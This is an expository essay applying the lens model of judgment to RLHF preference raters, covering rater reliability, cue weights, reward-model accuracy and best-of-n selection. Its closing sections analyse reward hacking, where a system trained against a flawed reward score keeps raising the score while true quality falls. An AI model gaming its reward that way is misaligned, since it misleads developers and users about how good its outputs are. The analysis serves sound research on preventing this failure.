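Raters' stated priorities may not be their considered ones, and choices that depart from them may not be lapses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* gives three reasons why the two may differ: people may lack insight, they may judge inconsistently, or the researchers may have measured cues that don't correspond to the qualities people have in mind. People seem to be better at recognizing their priorities than describing them. When 11 accounting students returned after judging 160 job offers, seven picked out their own cue weights from a display of 40 sets. A developer could likewise show raters their estimated weights and ask whether they stand by them. OpenAI instead had participants rank responses and then rate written criteria from −10 to 10, which gives researchers both choices and stated priorities from the same person.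 Still, reflection won't show a rater that a historical answer gives the wrong year.

The last candidate is what happens to the user afterwards. By this standard, a rater errs by choosing the response that would have left the user worse off. This is hard to check because the user normally acts on only one response, so nobody sees what would have happened with the other. Results also depend on luck and on what the user does with the advice, which lowers task predictability however well the rater reads the responses. Someone must also decide which outcome matters, since a user who returns every day may be getting good help or may have formed a bad habit.

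### Three roles for the rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that how a developer should choose among these criteria depends on why the raters' judgments should count (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their choice gives the developer a reason to act whether or not it matches any independent standard. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such authority, but that a representative group could acquire it if the developer consents.

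The lens model has something different to offer in each case.

| Role of the rater | Criterion | Terms available | Meaning of a difference in cue weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | The designers' choices | All, with the designers' consistency in place of R_e | Error, even if the rater's weights are wiser |
| Evidence about facts | The facts | All | Error if it lowers accuracy |
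| Evidence about a community's views | The spread of views in the community | All, if raters predict other people's views; otherwise R_s only | Possibly an accurate report of a minority view |
| Authority | None outside the raters' choices | R_s only | A difference of opinion |

Coyne places InstructGPT in the first row, partly because OpenAI gave less consideration to prospective raters who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant belongs in Coyne's evidence category because the company mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne's example for authority is "jury learning", in which a developer decides which groups of people determine the system's output, and in what proportions.

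*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), an example of the third row, applies the lens model to language models that imitate survey respondents. Its criterion is what real people answered, so a model can be wrong about those people even on a question with no true answer. If a developer asks a rater whether most people would find a joke offensive, the rater can be wrong in the same way. If the developer asks only for the rater's own reaction, the rater can hardly be wrong about it, but the pool of raters can still misrepresent the population.

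If raters have the authority to decide what counts as the right answer, their cue weights can't be wrong, and screening them for agreement defeats the purpose of asking them. Inconsistency is still a defect, because a rater who reverses a choice for no reason has given the developer no clear instruction and may have had no preference to express.

However, a cue weight can combine a value with a belief. For example, a rater who cares most about accuracy might pick long answers because they believe detail signals accuracy. The rater may well have authority over how much accuracy matters, but whether long answers are more accurate is a question of fact, which the rater can get wrong. A regression of the rater's choices on length gives a single weight that doesn't separate the value from the belief.

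Hammond faced this mixture in the 1970s, when Denver's police wanted new handgun ammunition. Dhami and Mumpower recount that public hearings had compared one bullet with another, which left policy makers arguing about ballistics and ballistics experts arguing about policy. Hammond and a colleague, Leonard Adelman, first established which considerations mattered to the policy makers: stopping a gunman, the severity of injuries, and danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on only those three points. Combining the ratings with equal weights identified a bullet that both the police and the city council accepted.

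In the same spirit, Coyne's main recommendation is that developers split annotation into separate qualities, each with its own raters, instructions and way of combining answers. Judging a medication dose requires evidence about facts, while judging offensiveness requires evidence about a community's views. Designers can choose the tone, but whether a system should take sides in a political controversy is a decision for someone with the authority to make it. This is more work for developers than collecting a single preference label, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts. But a single label has the serious problem that raters may not know whose standard to apply. Coyne doubts that InstructGPT's raters knew this when they had to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. If one rater applies company policy and another a personal view, their cue weights will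 differ even though neither has made an error.

### Comparing two judges

When researchers have no criterion, they can put a second judge in its place. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, give the lens model equation for this case:

r_A = G·R_1·R_2 + C·√(1 − R_1²)·√(1 − R_2²)

Here r_A is the agreement between the two judges, R_1 and R_2 are their consistencies, and G now measures the similarity of their policies. Suppose two raters have identical weights and consistencies of 0.8. With C at zero, their agreement is 0.64, and by the arcsine formula they choose the same response in about 72 percent of pairs. Two perfectly consistent raters with a policy similarity of 0.64 would agree equally often. Dhami and Olsson call the disagreement between the first two raters false disagreement, because their choices differ even though they weight the cues identically.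 False agreement also occurs, for instance between a rater who rewards length and one who rewards specific claims, when longer responses also tend to contain more specific claims.

In a 1966 study by Hammond, Wilkins and Todd, each participant tried to learn how a partner would judge, so the partner's answers served as the criterion. Karelaia and Hogarth left such studies out of their averages for this reason. In early experiments, people predicted their partners fairly well, and learned more about partners who judged reliably. Doherty and colleagues describe a reenactment of a bitter 1971 strike at Dow Chemical in which practiced negotiators did worse. Three negotiators from each side rated 25 possible contracts, for which no correct rating exists. After years of dealing with each other, they were confident that they understood their counterparts' priorities, but the weights in their ratings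 showed that they did not.

In Hammond's conflict experiments, researchers trained two people to rely on different cues and then had them settle on joint answers. Dhami and Olsson report that each pair's policies grew more alike over time, but the pair kept disagreeing about as much as before. People gave up their old cues faster than they took up new ones, so they became less consistent as their policies converged. A developer who has raters discuss hard cases and then checks only how often they agree might wrongly conclude that the discussion changed nothing.

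Comparing two judges can show whether they hold different standards or apply the same standards inconsistently, and which cues they weigh differently. It cannot show which judge is right, or whether either is, since two raters with the same mistaken weights will have a policy similarity of one.

*Whose Alignment?* compares language models with organizations in this way. It fits the same form of logistic regression to each side's decisions and computes the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, which is 1 when they are proportional and −1 when they are opposite. For uncorrelated cues on a common scale, this is the calculation that gave a matching of 0.6 in the example of length and specific claims. When cues are correlated, the cosine can be low even though the two policies produce nearly the same judgments. The cosine also ignores thresholds, so a lenient judge and a harsh one can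 have a cosine of 1.

One half of the study covers 1,000 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, each described by 45 yes-or-no features, such as delay or access to counsel. Similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Describing the court's weights in the prompt raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity by 0.91 but barely changed that of models already close to the court. Similarity correlated with accuracy at 0.85. But accuracy here means reaching the same ruling as the court, so both figures measure closeness to the court and not whether it weighed the cases well.

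The other half uses 1,000 German consumer loans from the 1970s. Five models had similarities between −0.25 and 0.06 and were right on 44 to 54 percent of a balanced sample, compared with 71.5 percent for the regression. *Whose Alignment?* treats the labels as a bank's decisions and finds that the bank's policy gave noticeable weight to sex and marital status and to foreign-worker status. When the researchers described this policy to the models, the models relied more on legitimate cues such as the applicant's checking account, but four of the five relied less on foreign-worker status. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't show whether the bank's weights reflect real risk or discrimination.

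The labels may record repayment rather than the bank's decisions. The UCI Machine Learning Repository hosts a version of the loan data in which "good" and "bad" record whether the borrower complied with the contract, and *South German Credit Data* describes that version as a correction of the widely used one. If the labels mean the same in both, the study had a criterion after all. Its regression would have estimated which features went with repayment, and the low similarities would mean that the models weighted the cues badly for predicting it. The 70 percent of loans labeled good would not be the bank's approval rate, especially as bad loans are heavily oversampled, according to the corrected version's documentation. Grok 4.1 Fast approved 99.5 percent of applicants after being told that it approved too few compared with that 70 percent. The weight on foreign-worker status would describe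 repayment among people who had already received loans, and the bank's treatment of foreign applicants would remain unknown.

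## How to estimate the parts from preference labels

To divide rater errors into the lens model's parts, researchers need data that an ordinary preference dataset lacks: repeated choices by the same rater, choices by several raters on the same pairs, measurements of the cues, and right answers for some of the pairs.

### The design

Each rater should judge some pairs twice, a few weeks apart, with the repeats mixed in among new pairs and not announced. Developers can then use how often the two choices agree to estimate the rater's reliability, the share of variance that comes from stable judgment. The estimate will be too high if raters remember their first answers, and too low if they have changed their minds about what makes a good response. Alwin (1989), in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*, excludes such real change from the definition of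 unreliability, so developers should at least keep the instructions the same between sessions. Survey organizations have long reinterviewed some respondents for the same purpose. *The Twelfth Morris Hansen Lecture Simple Response Variance Then and Now* describes how statisticians extended the method to three or more repeats and to answers with more than two categories. The extension to more categories would suit graded preference scales.

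The interface should also randomize the order of the two responses, and do so again for the repeat. If the order stayed the same, a rater who always picks the response on the left would give the same answer both times and look perfectly reliable. With a new random order, this rater's two answers agree only half the time.

Researchers can estimate how strongly raters' judgments correlate from the pairs that several raters label. If each rater labeled a separate set of pairs, researchers couldn't tell whether the labels differed because of the raters or because of the pairs.

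Researchers measure each cue in both responses and use the difference to predict the choice. A program can count words, but people or a language model have to code cues such as specificity or tone. Having two coders work on some of the same responses shows how accurate the coding is.

The pairs with a known criterion should be a random sample. Filling this subset with pairs that contain a known error can change which cues predict quality and how well they predict it. Medical researchers face the same problem with rare diseases, because they need enough sick patients in the sample. In a 2017 Brunswik Society newsletter, Hamm, Kaufmann and colleagues describe using records of patients with fever to explore how the proportion of sick patients affects the criterion side of the lens.

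| Data collected | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| The same rater's repeated choices | Reliability, and so the amount of inconsistency |
| Several raters' choices on the same pairs | The correlation between raters and, with reliability, between their stable judgments |
| Coded cues | The rater's cue weights and R_s |
| A known criterion for some pairs | Achievement and, with the cues, R_e, G and C |

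### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Fifty raters each label 200 of 2,000 response pairs, with five raters per pair, and each rater relabels 40 of their pairs later. Specialists establish which response is better in 500 of the 2,000 pairs. Raters agree with their own earlier choices 68 percent of the time, with each other 63 percent of the time, and with the specialists 60 percent of the time.

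Converting these percentages to correlations takes some assumptions. A rater's impression of the difference between two responses is the sum of a stable judgment and noise, and both are normally distributed. The noise is independent from one occasion to the next, from one rater to another, and of the criterion. Position is random. The arcsine formula for pairwise accuracy then applies to any two sets of choices, and solving it for the correlation gives

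correlation = sin(π × (agreement − 1/2))

The raters repeated 68 percent of their choices on retest, which gives a reliability of sin(0.18π), or about 0.54. So 54 percent of the variance in their impressions is stable and 46 percent is noise. The noise share is this large because raters choosing at random would still repeat half of their choices.

Agreement of 63 percent between raters implies a correlation of about 0.40. Noise in both raters' choices lowers this correlation. If the raters are equally reliable, dividing by their reliability, 0.54, corrects for the noise and gives a correlation of about 0.74 between their stable judgments. (If their reliabilities differ, the divisor is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.) The raters therefore have broadly similar standards, and most of their disagreement is noise.

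An accuracy of 60 percent gives an achievement of about 0.31. This time only one side of the correlation contains rater noise, so the divisor is the square root of the reliability, which is 0.73. The result, 0.42, is the achievement these raters would have if they always acted on their stable judgments.

We can estimate matching, G, by assuming that the coded cues predict the criterion with an R_e of 0.7, that C is zero, and that the raters make no stable use of unmeasured cues. The cue model then reproduces all of the stable judgment, so R_s is the square root of reliability, 0.73. With inconsistency removed, achievement is 0.42 and equals G × R_e, so G is 0.42 / 0.7, or about 0.60.

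Perfect consistency alone would raise these raters' accuracy from 60 to 64 percent, weighting the cues correctly alone would raise it to 67 percent, and both together would raise it to 75 percent. The wrong weights lower their accuracy more than noise does, even though noise makes up almost half the variance in their impressions.

The second assumption behind the last step can fail even when C is zero, for instance if a rater likes friendly greetings and nobody has coded them as a cue. Researchers who have coded the cues can avoid both assumptions by fitting the two regressions and correlating their predictions, which gives G directly. Researchers without a usable model of the rater can still divide achievement by R_e, which gives the product of G and R_s (0.44 here) as long as C is zero. Hogarth and Karelaia call this product "linear cognitive ability" and use it to measure how well someone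 applies a weighted sum, without separating errors in the weights from errors in applying them.

The matching estimate of 0.60 is also much less precise than it looks. The specialists' 500 pairs yield 2,500 labels, but the five raters of a pair tend to make the same mistake, so the labels contain less information than 2,500 independent ones would. The 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 57 to 63 percent. Even if the researchers knew reliability and R_e exactly, that interval would allow matching to be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.76.

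### Low R_s without inconsistency

Now suppose the regression of the raters' choices on the cues gives an R_s of 0.60 instead of 0.73. The cues then account for 36 percent of the variance. The repeats show that another 46 percent is noise. The remaining 18 percent is stable judgment that the cue model missed, such as a steady dislike of flattery. Without the repeats, an analyst might attribute the full 64 percent that the cues leave unexplained to inconsistency.

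This mistake also affects the estimate of how well the raters weight the cues. With C still at zero, matching is now 0.31 / (0.7 × 0.60), or about 0.74. The raters weight the measured cues better than the first calculation implied, and the difference comes from an unmeasured cue that doesn't help them.

R_s equals the correlation between the cue model's prediction and the rater's stable judgment, multiplied by the square root of the rater's reliability. If R_s is close to the square root of reliability, the cue model captures nearly all of the stable judgment, and the remaining variation in the labels is noise. If R_s is much lower, researchers should check for a missing cue or a nonlinear relationship between a cue and the judgment before they blame the rater. If R_s is higher, the regression has probably fitted chance patterns in the labels.

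Measuring a cue badly has much the same effect as leaving it out, and it can also shift weight to another cue. Suppose a perfectly consistent rater judges only by how specific a response is. The coders' specificity scores correlate 0.8 with what the rater sees, and specificity correlates 0.5 with length, which a program counts exactly. A regression on the coded scores and length gives an R_s of 0.82 rather than 1, and it gives length a weight of 0.21 even though the rater ignores length. Programs can count words without error but nobody can measure specificity that well, so any regression that finds raters reward length should be read with caution.

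The rater can also misread a cue, for instance by skimming past a claim. *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (1994) separates how reliably forecasters acquire information from how reliably they process it. If a rater's repeated choices are inconsistent, either step could be the source. To tell them apart, researchers could have raters score the cue itself twice, for example by asking each time how specific a response seems.

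*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) provides an example of the trap. Kitch and Shah study how evaluators combine ratings of separate qualities into an overall score. They used about 27,800 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and similar numbers of reviews of the same papers by two language models. Each review rated soundness, presentation and contribution. For each kind of reviewer, Kitch and Shah found the function of these three ratings that best fitted the overall scores, and treated the remaining error as a measure of how consistent the preferences were. The error was 1.25 for people and 0.32 for GPT-4o.

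This is a reasonable measure of consistency across a whole body of reviews, and Kitch and Shah expected a single model to be more uniform than a crowd. But the human figure pools many reviewers, who may each apply a different standard consistently or may care about something outside the three ratings. Without repeated reviews, we can tell little from it about whether any one reviewer is inconsistent in the lens model's sense.

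### Correlated cues, curves, binary labels and small samples

Longer responses tend to contain more specific claims, so it is hard to tell from a regression which of the two a rater rewards. If the cues correlate 0.8, the standard error of each weight is about 1.7 times as large as with uncorrelated cues. R_s and G are less affected because they depend only on the predictions. Researchers who need only these terms can combine such cues into one. Those who need the separate weights can break the correlation by editing responses, for instance by adding words but no claims. They should still calculate R_e and G on unedited pairs, because raters who use length as a sign of detail may judge ordinary responses well and padded ones badly.

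Weights can also mislead when the rater's rule is not a weighted sum. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it may then be impossible to assess the importance of a single cue. Suppose a rater approves a response only if it is both specific and clear, so the two qualities count equally. The sample contains 400 responses that are specific but unclear, and 100 of each of the other three kinds. A linear regression gives specificity a weight of 0.38 and clarity a weight of 0.62, purely because of this imbalance in the sample. Kitch and Shah prove that such imbalances can even make the less important of two criteria look more important.

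Their remedy assumes only that a higher rating on one quality never lowers the overall score. They fit a flexible function with this property and add a penalty for departing from a weighted sum. They set the strength of the penalty using held-out data, so the method can fall back on a weighted sum when that predicts best. In simulations where evaluators used a weighted sum, the method did about as well as linear regression. When the lowest rating determined the overall score, linear regression's error was about 1.2 times the new method's with 50 observations and over 13 times with 1,000.

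On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, which cover six qualities such as cleanliness and location, the method predicted overall ratings with 8 to 12 percent less error than linear regression. Most of the regression's error was noise that no such function could predict, and the method removed 54 to 69 percent of the rest. If preference raters are similar, allowing for curves and interactions would raise R_s only slightly but might substantially change the estimated importance of the cues.

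Reviewers for ICLR 2026 did not combine their ratings of a paper's individual qualities as a weighted sum. Across 75,859 reviews, a linear function predicted held-out scores worse than any of the more flexible ones. An extra point on one quality added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other qualities were rated 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were rated 3 or 4. A single regression weight between these figures would be too high for weak papers and too low for strong ones.

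The method assumes that a higher value is never worse, which is plausible when its inputs are the evaluators' own ratings of each quality. With preference labels, length breaks this assumption if raters like detail up to about a page and then lose patience. To adapt the method to such a cue, researchers can fit a curve or divide responses into length bands, then check on held-out labels whether this predicts better than a straight line. They should transform the length of each response before taking the difference, because adding 300 words to a short answer has a different effect from adding them to a long one.

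Preference labels are also binary, while the lens model equation normally uses scores. A linear regression on choices coded 0 and 1 understates consistency. Even if a rater never wavers, and the measured cues determine the rater's impressions completely, R_s comes out at only about 0.80 for normally distributed impressions. A logistic regression instead predicts the log-odds of a choice, and researchers can calculate R_s from it as

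R_s = √(V / (V + 3.29))

where V is the variance of the predicted log-odds and 3.29 is the variance of the standard logistic distribution. This puts R_s on nearly the same scale as the square root of reliability, so that the two can be compared. The same step works for R_e when the criterion says only which response is better. The intercept is useful too: if the cue differences are always the left response minus the right one, it measures the rater's preference for a position.

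Hamm and Yang (2016), in *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria*, compared linear and logistic versions of the lens model equation on yes-or-no judgments about patients. The logistic version accounted for more of the judges' achievement, but correlated cues harmed it more when there were few cases. For up to a quarter of the participants, different methods disagreed on which cue was most important, so a developer should not rely heavily on one rater's top cue under one method.

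They also tried adjusting each judgment by the judge's confidence, which raised achievement slightly but made more work for the judges. If raters already mark how strongly they prefer a response, keeping those answers instead of reducing them to binary labels would make the cue weights easier to estimate.

Small samples may be the most common problem. With 12 cues and 60 labels, a linear regression on the choices of a rater who picks at random would give an R_s of about 0.45. Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM covers about 21 rated responses per participant, far too few to estimate 12 weights for each person. Having few repeats also makes retest agreement imprecise. With 40 repeats, one rater's agreement of 68 percent has a confidence interval of about 54 to 82 percent.

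Testing each regression on labels it was not fitted to removes the false consistency. A hierarchical model helps with the weights by estimating all raters' weights together and pulling each rater's toward the group average, most strongly for raters with few labels. This works well if raters mostly differ in degree, but it can hide a small group with quite different standards.

Researchers can also pool raters completely. In the same Brunswik Society newsletter, Hamm, Nurek and Kostopoulou describe a study in which more than 200 British family doctors each read over 40 case descriptions and decided whether to refer the patient urgently for possible cancer. The number of doctors who would refer a patient can be used as the group's judgment on a continuous scale. Hamm and colleagues note that this assumes the doctors think alike, at least within subgroups. When raters differ, their disagreement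 lowers the R_s of a single regression on all their separate choices.

### Other ways to divide the errors

Several other methods separate rating errors into parts with less data than the full design. Dawid-Skene models, which date from 1979, need only several raters per item. They estimate the right answers and each rater's error rates together. The procedure can start from the majority answer on each item, calculate how often each rater departs from it, recalculate the answers with more weight on the accurate raters, and repeat until the estimates settle. If the order within each pair is random, each rater has a single error rate. A later model, GLAD, also estimates the difficulty of each item.

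The basic model assumes that raters err independently given the right answer. Shared cue weights badly violate this assumption. In the invented example, raters agree with each other on 63 percent of pairs. If their errors were independent and equally frequent, that much agreement would mean they were right about 75 percent of the time, but they are right only 60 percent of the time. Adding raters doesn't solve the problem. With a very large panel, the model would assign a probability near 1 to every answer it chose, and about a third of those answers would be wrong. Researchers can limit the problem by setting the model's answers to the specialists' answers on pairs that specialists have checked, but the model still gives the same error rate to an erratic rater and a consistent but misguided one.

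In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew and colleagues estimate how much of the variation in errors comes from items, annotators and occasions. They tested their framework on VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and explained each answer. Two months later, the annotators judged whether each answer and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was.

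When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the group's best-supported answer as errors, the variance was 0.55 between items, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between trials. On the log-odds scale used here, the model fixes the remaining variance at 3.29, so items account for about 14 percent of the total, annotators for 2 percent and trials for 1 percent. When they instead counted an answer as an error if the annotator later rejected it, the variance between items fell to almost nothing and the variance between annotators rose to 1.41. They conclude that disagreement in this dataset reflects stable differences between people more than difficult items. The reversal shows that the estimates depend heavily on how errors are defined, although any estimate of the variation between annotators is rough because there were only four.

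Chew and colleagues scored each label in two ways, once by whether it matched the consensus and once by a rule that also considered the explanation, and treated the two scores as two "trials." No annotator labeled the same item afresh, so the variance of 0.05 measures a difference between scoring rules, not inconsistency. The later self-reviews, in which a typical annotator rejected about 7 percent of their own earlier answers, come closer to a retest, but accepting an old explanation is easier than arriving at the same answer again.

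Chew and colleagues also tested whether features of the text, such as sentence length and word overlap, predicted errors, and found almost no effect. This test shows where errors occur but not which cues the annotators used, because an annotator could rely heavily on word overlap and still be wrong equally often at every level of it. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error, but this result is partly circular because Chew and colleagues called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one answer to it. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's answers unusually often. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect a shared shortcut, such as giving word overlap too much weight. Finding out would require coding the cues and measuring how they relate to both the correct answers and the annotators' answers.

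*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) divides disagreement between judges into level noise and pattern noise. Level noise is the difference between generally harsh and generally lenient judges. Pattern noise is the disagreement over particular cases that remains after removing this difference. Part of it is occasion noise, the variation in one judge's answers to the same case, and the rest is stable pattern noise. A pairwise choice has no level noise, because a harsh rater marks down both responses equally. In the invented example, 46 percent of the variance in impressions is occasion noise, 14 percent is stable pattern noise, and the raters share the other 40 percent.

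These figures don't require a criterion, so estimating them is a practical first step for a developer who has repeats and shared pairs but no right answers. But without a criterion, the developer can't tell whether the shared 40 percent is sound judgment or a mistake the raters share. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein classify a shared mistake as bias, which they treat separately from noise. In their commentary on the book, Doherty and colleagues turn to the lens model equation, which divides accuracy into parts instead.

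| Component | Nearest lens term | What it leaves out or mixes together |
|---|---|---|
| Rater error rate (Dawid-Skene) | Achievement, measured against an inferred answer | The cause of the errors, and mistakes most raters share |
| Item difficulty (Chew and colleagues) | Low R_e | Mixes unpredictable answers with cue weights that are wrong for everyone |
| Annotator tendency (Chew and colleagues) | Differences between raters in G and in stable use of unmeasured cues | The cues responsible |
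| Level noise | None for pairwise choices | Matters only when raters give scores |
| Stable pattern noise | Differences in raters' cue weights, including on unmeasured cues | Whose weights are better |
| Occasion noise, or session noise in Chew and colleagues | One minus reliability | Mixes misread cues with uneven use of them |

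## What a reward model keeps from each error

Psychologists found that a regression fitted to a judge's decisions often predicts the criterion better than the judge does. They call this judgmental bootstrapping (unrelated to statistical resampling), and Karelaia and Hogarth credit it to Goldberg in 1970, Dawes in 1971 and Camerer in 1981. The regression is fitted without the right answers, so it copies the judge's cue weights, mistakes included, but applies them the same way every time. A reward model is also a model of people's judgments, so it should likewise remove raters' inconsistency and keep their mistaken weights.

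### Judges and models of judges

A regression that replaces the judge has a consistency (R_s) of 1, so the C term in the lens model equation is zero and the regression's achievement is G·R_e. The judge's own achievement is G·R_e·R_s plus the C term, so the regression is more accurate unless the judge's knowledge beyond the measured cues outweighs the judge's inconsistency. With Karelaia and Hogarth's average values for G, R_e and R_s, C would have to reach about 0.35 for the judge to match the regression, and its average was 0.05. For experts, C would have to reach about 0.23, and its average was 0.17, so a model of an expert should be only slightly more accurate than the expert.

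Across the 259 environments, mean G·R_e was 0.64 and mean achievement was 0.55. The model's advantage over the judge was larger when researchers gave judges the cue values, when the cues overlapped little, when the judges had less expertise, and when they had no chance to learn the task. It also grew when judges were less consistent and when the task was more predictable. Preference raters meet only some of these conditions. Many are not experts and few learn whether they chose well, but they have to find the cues themselves, and the cues in a written answer overlap considerably.

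Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies with feedback or practice and found a smaller average advantage of 0.07. The model did better than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks. The advantage was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, though they found no clear evidence that expertise caused the difference. In Dawes's own study, an admissions committee judged 111 graduate school applicants, and a model of the committee predicted later faculty ratings better than the committee did, by 0.06. Correcting for measurement error and other artifacts raised the overall figure to 0.23 on a subset of the studies, but a developer works with uncorrected labels.

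In one of the exceptions, clinicians who estimated IQ from Rorschach profiles beat the models of themselves by 0.14 to 0.17, presumably because they noticed something that a weighted sum of the coded cues missed. Karelaia and Hogarth also warn that such a model can only really be tested on new cases, whereas G·R_e describes the cases used to fit it.

### The limit with unlimited labels

A psychologist usually fits one regression per judge, but a reward model learns from many raters at once. Most pairs have a single label, so noise has to average out across similar pairs rather than across repeated labels of one pair. If the noise is independent, as in the invented example of the fifty raters, and also unrelated to anything in the responses, the model can't predict it from the text, and with enough labels the scores approach the stable judgment.

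Noise shrinks the gaps between scores but keeps the responses in the same order. A gap of 2 predicts that raters choose the better response 88 percent of the time. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, they choose it 73 percent of the time, and the fitted gap falls to about 1.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove a version of this result. Under the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions about error, a neural network given numerical representations of the text recovers the differences in worth as comparisons accumulate. They add that choosing the best response requires only the right order, so the exact distribution of rater errors matters less for that purpose. Raters still need to pick the better response more than half the time, and more often as the gap in worth widens.

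The "true" reward in this theorem is whatever the raters' choices center on, including any bias they all share.

The reward model's achievement therefore tends to

r_a / √reliability

This is the same correction for inconsistency as in the invented example, but here it describes a model that the developer could have. For the rater whose matching, consistency and task predictability are all 0.8, reliability is 0.64 if the measured cues capture all of the stable judgment, and its square root is 0.8. The correction raises achievement from 0.512 to 0.64, and pairwise accuracy from 67 to 72 percent. Matching remains at 0.8 because every label reflects the same wrong weights.

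A reward model can thus be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Even at this limit, it would match only about 80 percent of new labels from the same rater, so not every mismatch with held-out labels is a fault in the model.

### Cues that nobody coded

A regression on a dozen coded cues discards the rest of the judge's policy. A neural reward model takes the whole response as input, so it can also learn from a physician's habit of rejecting answers with a wrong dose, even if no analyst has coded dose errors. Ordinary bootstrapping loses this knowledge along with the C term. If the network can't distinguish a wrong dose from a correct one, however, the physician's rejections are indistinguishable from noise.

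The reward model also learns raters' consistent reactions to things unrelated to quality. In one version of the invented example, the raters had an achievement of 0.31 and a reliability of 0.54, and 18 percent of the variance in their impressions came from a stable reaction to something uncoded and irrelevant. A reward model with unlimited labels learns this reaction and reaches an achievement of only 0.42, compared with about 0.52 for a regression on the coded cues, which leaves the reaction out. The reward model ranks 64 percent of pairs correctly, and the regression ranks 67 percent correctly.

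So a crude model of a few good cues can be more accurate than a closer imitation of the raters. Which is more accurate depends on how much of the raters' uncoded judgment is valid, and a developer can find that out only by checking the judgments against a criterion.

### Picking the best of many responses

The simplest way to improve a system's responses with a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which means generating n responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. If score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation r, a response that scores one standard deviation above the mean is, on average, r standard deviations above the mean in quality. The highest of 16 independent normal scores is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of 16 responses with a perfect reward model raises quality by about 1.77 standard deviations.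 The gain falls to 1.41 at a correlation of 0.8 and to 1.13 at 0.64.

The next table applies this to four situations in which raters have the same accuracy. It assumes unlimited labels, independent noise, and no stable judgment beyond the measured cues.

| Situation | Accuracy of the labels | Reward model's achievement | Reward model's accuracy | Gain from the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms at 0.8 | 67.1% | 0.64 | 72.1% | 1.13 |
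| Right weights, erratic rater | 67.1% | 0.80 | 79.5% | 1.41 |
| Wrong weights, steady rater | 67.1% | 0.512 | 67.1% | 0.90 |
| Faultless rater, harder task | 67.1% | 0.512 | 67.1% | 0.90 |

Labels from the erratic rater are more than 1.5 times as valuable as labels from the steady rater with the wrong weights, although both sets would score the same on a check of label accuracy. A developer who screened raters only by how often they repeat their own choices would hire the steady rater, whose labels are less valuable.

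The normal model has some experimental support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model response optimization as choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons. Their theory predicts that the largest achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested this with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons that a 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled in place of people. The prediction fitted well, and the trend persisted when noise changed 33.6 percent of the labels.

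### Over-optimization

If all the variables were jointly normal, more selection would always help. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses would raise true quality on average by 3.24 standard deviations times the correlation between score and quality, and wrong weights would only slow the improvement. In practice, the score often keeps rising after true quality has started to fall, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking.

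Wrong weights can produce this when a cue stops being a good sign at high values. The rater described earlier gives specific claims a weight of 0.2 and length a weight of 0.6, when the weights that predict accuracy are 0.6 and 0.2. More realistically, suppose extra length helps only up to one standard deviation above average and then does harm (formally, 0.1 times the square of length is subtracted from quality). If the cues are independent and normal, training against the score with the usual penalty for moving away from the original system shifts each cue in proportion to its weight in the score, so length rises by three standard deviations for every one that specific claims rise.

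Quality peaks at a gain of 0.4, when length has risen by two standard deviations. When length has risen by four, quality is back where it started, but the score is twice what it was at the peak. With the correct weights, the same amount of movement would have gone mostly into specific claims and raised quality by about 2.5. Independent noise in the labels doesn't change the relative weights, so it doesn't send the system in the wrong direction.

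A good correlation between reward and true value on ordinary responses offers little protection when responses are selected by reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Two are common, with a probability of 0.49 each, and have true values of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 0.02 and a true value of 0.4, but it gets the highest reward because it is extreme on a spurious feature. Reward and true value correlate at about 0.88, better than in any row of the table above. Best-of-n sampling raises the expected true value from 0.74 to a peak of only 0.84, at four draws. The expected value falls to 0.76 with 16 draws and 0.47 with 100, when the rare response has very likely been drawn and therefore selected.

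Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, liken this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that as n grows, true reward under best-of-n sampling rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once. In one experiment, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality only among the top-scoring ones. True reward rose and then fell as n grew. A rule that favors high scores without always taking the highest did about 10 percent better than best-of-n from around 50 samples onward, even when the reversal affected only the top 5 percent.

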